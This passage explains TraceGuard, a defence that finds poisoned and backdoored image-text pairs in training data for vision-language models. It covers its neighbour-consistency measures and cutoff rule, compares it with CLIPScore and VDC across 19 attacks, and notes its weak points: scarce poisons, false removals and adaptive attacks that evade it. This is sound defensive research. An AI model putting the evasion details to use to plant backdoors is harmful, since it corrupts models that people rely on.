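Checking whether a caption fits its picture does little against an attack like Shadowcast. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for relationships across the whole dataset. The reasoning is that a small group of poisons can only have an effect if they push the model in the same direction, so they probably share something, like the logos in Silent Branding, even if each pair looks normal.

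TraceGuard uses a ready-made network to turn every picture and text into a vector. One of its measures finds the k pictures most similar to picture i and asks whether their texts are also similar:

S(i) = (1/k) Σ (similarity of text i to text j)

The sum is over those k = 10 neighbours, and a low value is suspicious. A second measure does the same in the other direction, starting from similar texts. Two more check for other disagreements between the picture neighbours and the text neighbours. Of the last two, one checks for phrases that recur in the dataset, and the other for phrases whose removal makes a text more like those of similar pictures. This last test resembles ONION's, but it measures how well a text fits with other examples rather than how fluent it is.

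The program combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the top 10%. To choose how much to remove, it tries several cutoffs and picks the share p that maximises

p × (c − 2)

where c is the average count among the pairs above the cutoff minus the average among the rest, and must be at least 1. It then refines the selection by looking for shared phrases or a sharp drop in the scores. It does not need to know the attack or the number of poisons.

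Li and colleagues tested 19 attacks. On average, TraceGuard found 98.44% of the poisons and wrongly removed 5.38% of the clean pairs. Of the earlier filters, VDC had the highest average detection rate, finding 46.90% of the poisons, but it removed 23.04% of the clean pairs. VDC uses vision-language models to check whether pictures and text agree. The table gives the detection and false alarm rates for some of the attacks. CLIPScore measures the similarity between a picture and its text.

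| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% / 4.8% | 32% / 31.0% | 100% / 4.8% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% / 4.1% | 93.8% / 31.1% | 91.3% / 4.1% |
| Shadowcast | 0% / 5.2% | 14% / 23.4% | 100% / 7.4% |
| CBV (clean-label backdoor) | 7.6% / 4.9% | 8.0% / 10.6% | 90.0% / 5.8% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 98.4% / 5.4% |

The simple similarity score did as well as TraceGuard on the first two attacks. TraceGuard did better on attacks such as Shadowcast and CBV, whose pairs look plausible one at a time. At its average rates, TraceGuard would remove about 492 poisons and 511 clean pairs from a dataset of 10,000 pairs, 500 of them poisoned. VDC would remove about 235 poisons and 2,189 clean pairs.

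A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. With ToxicTextCLIP, the few poisons that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep attack success at 78.98% after the detected ones were removed, compared with 1.55% when every poison was removed. The remaining success rate was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks, though at least one of those 13 had barely worked to begin with.

TraceGuard also had trouble when poisons were scarce. It missed the poisons from an attack called BadCLIP++ at all four of the poisoning rates below 5% that the researchers tried. Attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked could also hide from it, though this sometimes made their attacks much weaker. One adapted version of BadCLIP++ reduced detection to 1%, but its success rate without any defence fell from 87% to 8%. Another adapted attack lost less of its effectiveness. TraceGuard found only 13% of its poisons, and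 the attack succeeded 16% of the time after filtering, compared with under 2% before it was adapted.

Like the spectral checks with fixed quotas, TraceGuard removes data even when none of it is poisoned. It discarded 5% to 10% of the data in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in one that mixed several sources. Ordinary captions repeat phrases, and pictures from different sources can form their own groups. TraceGuard can misclassify both patterns as signs of poisoning.
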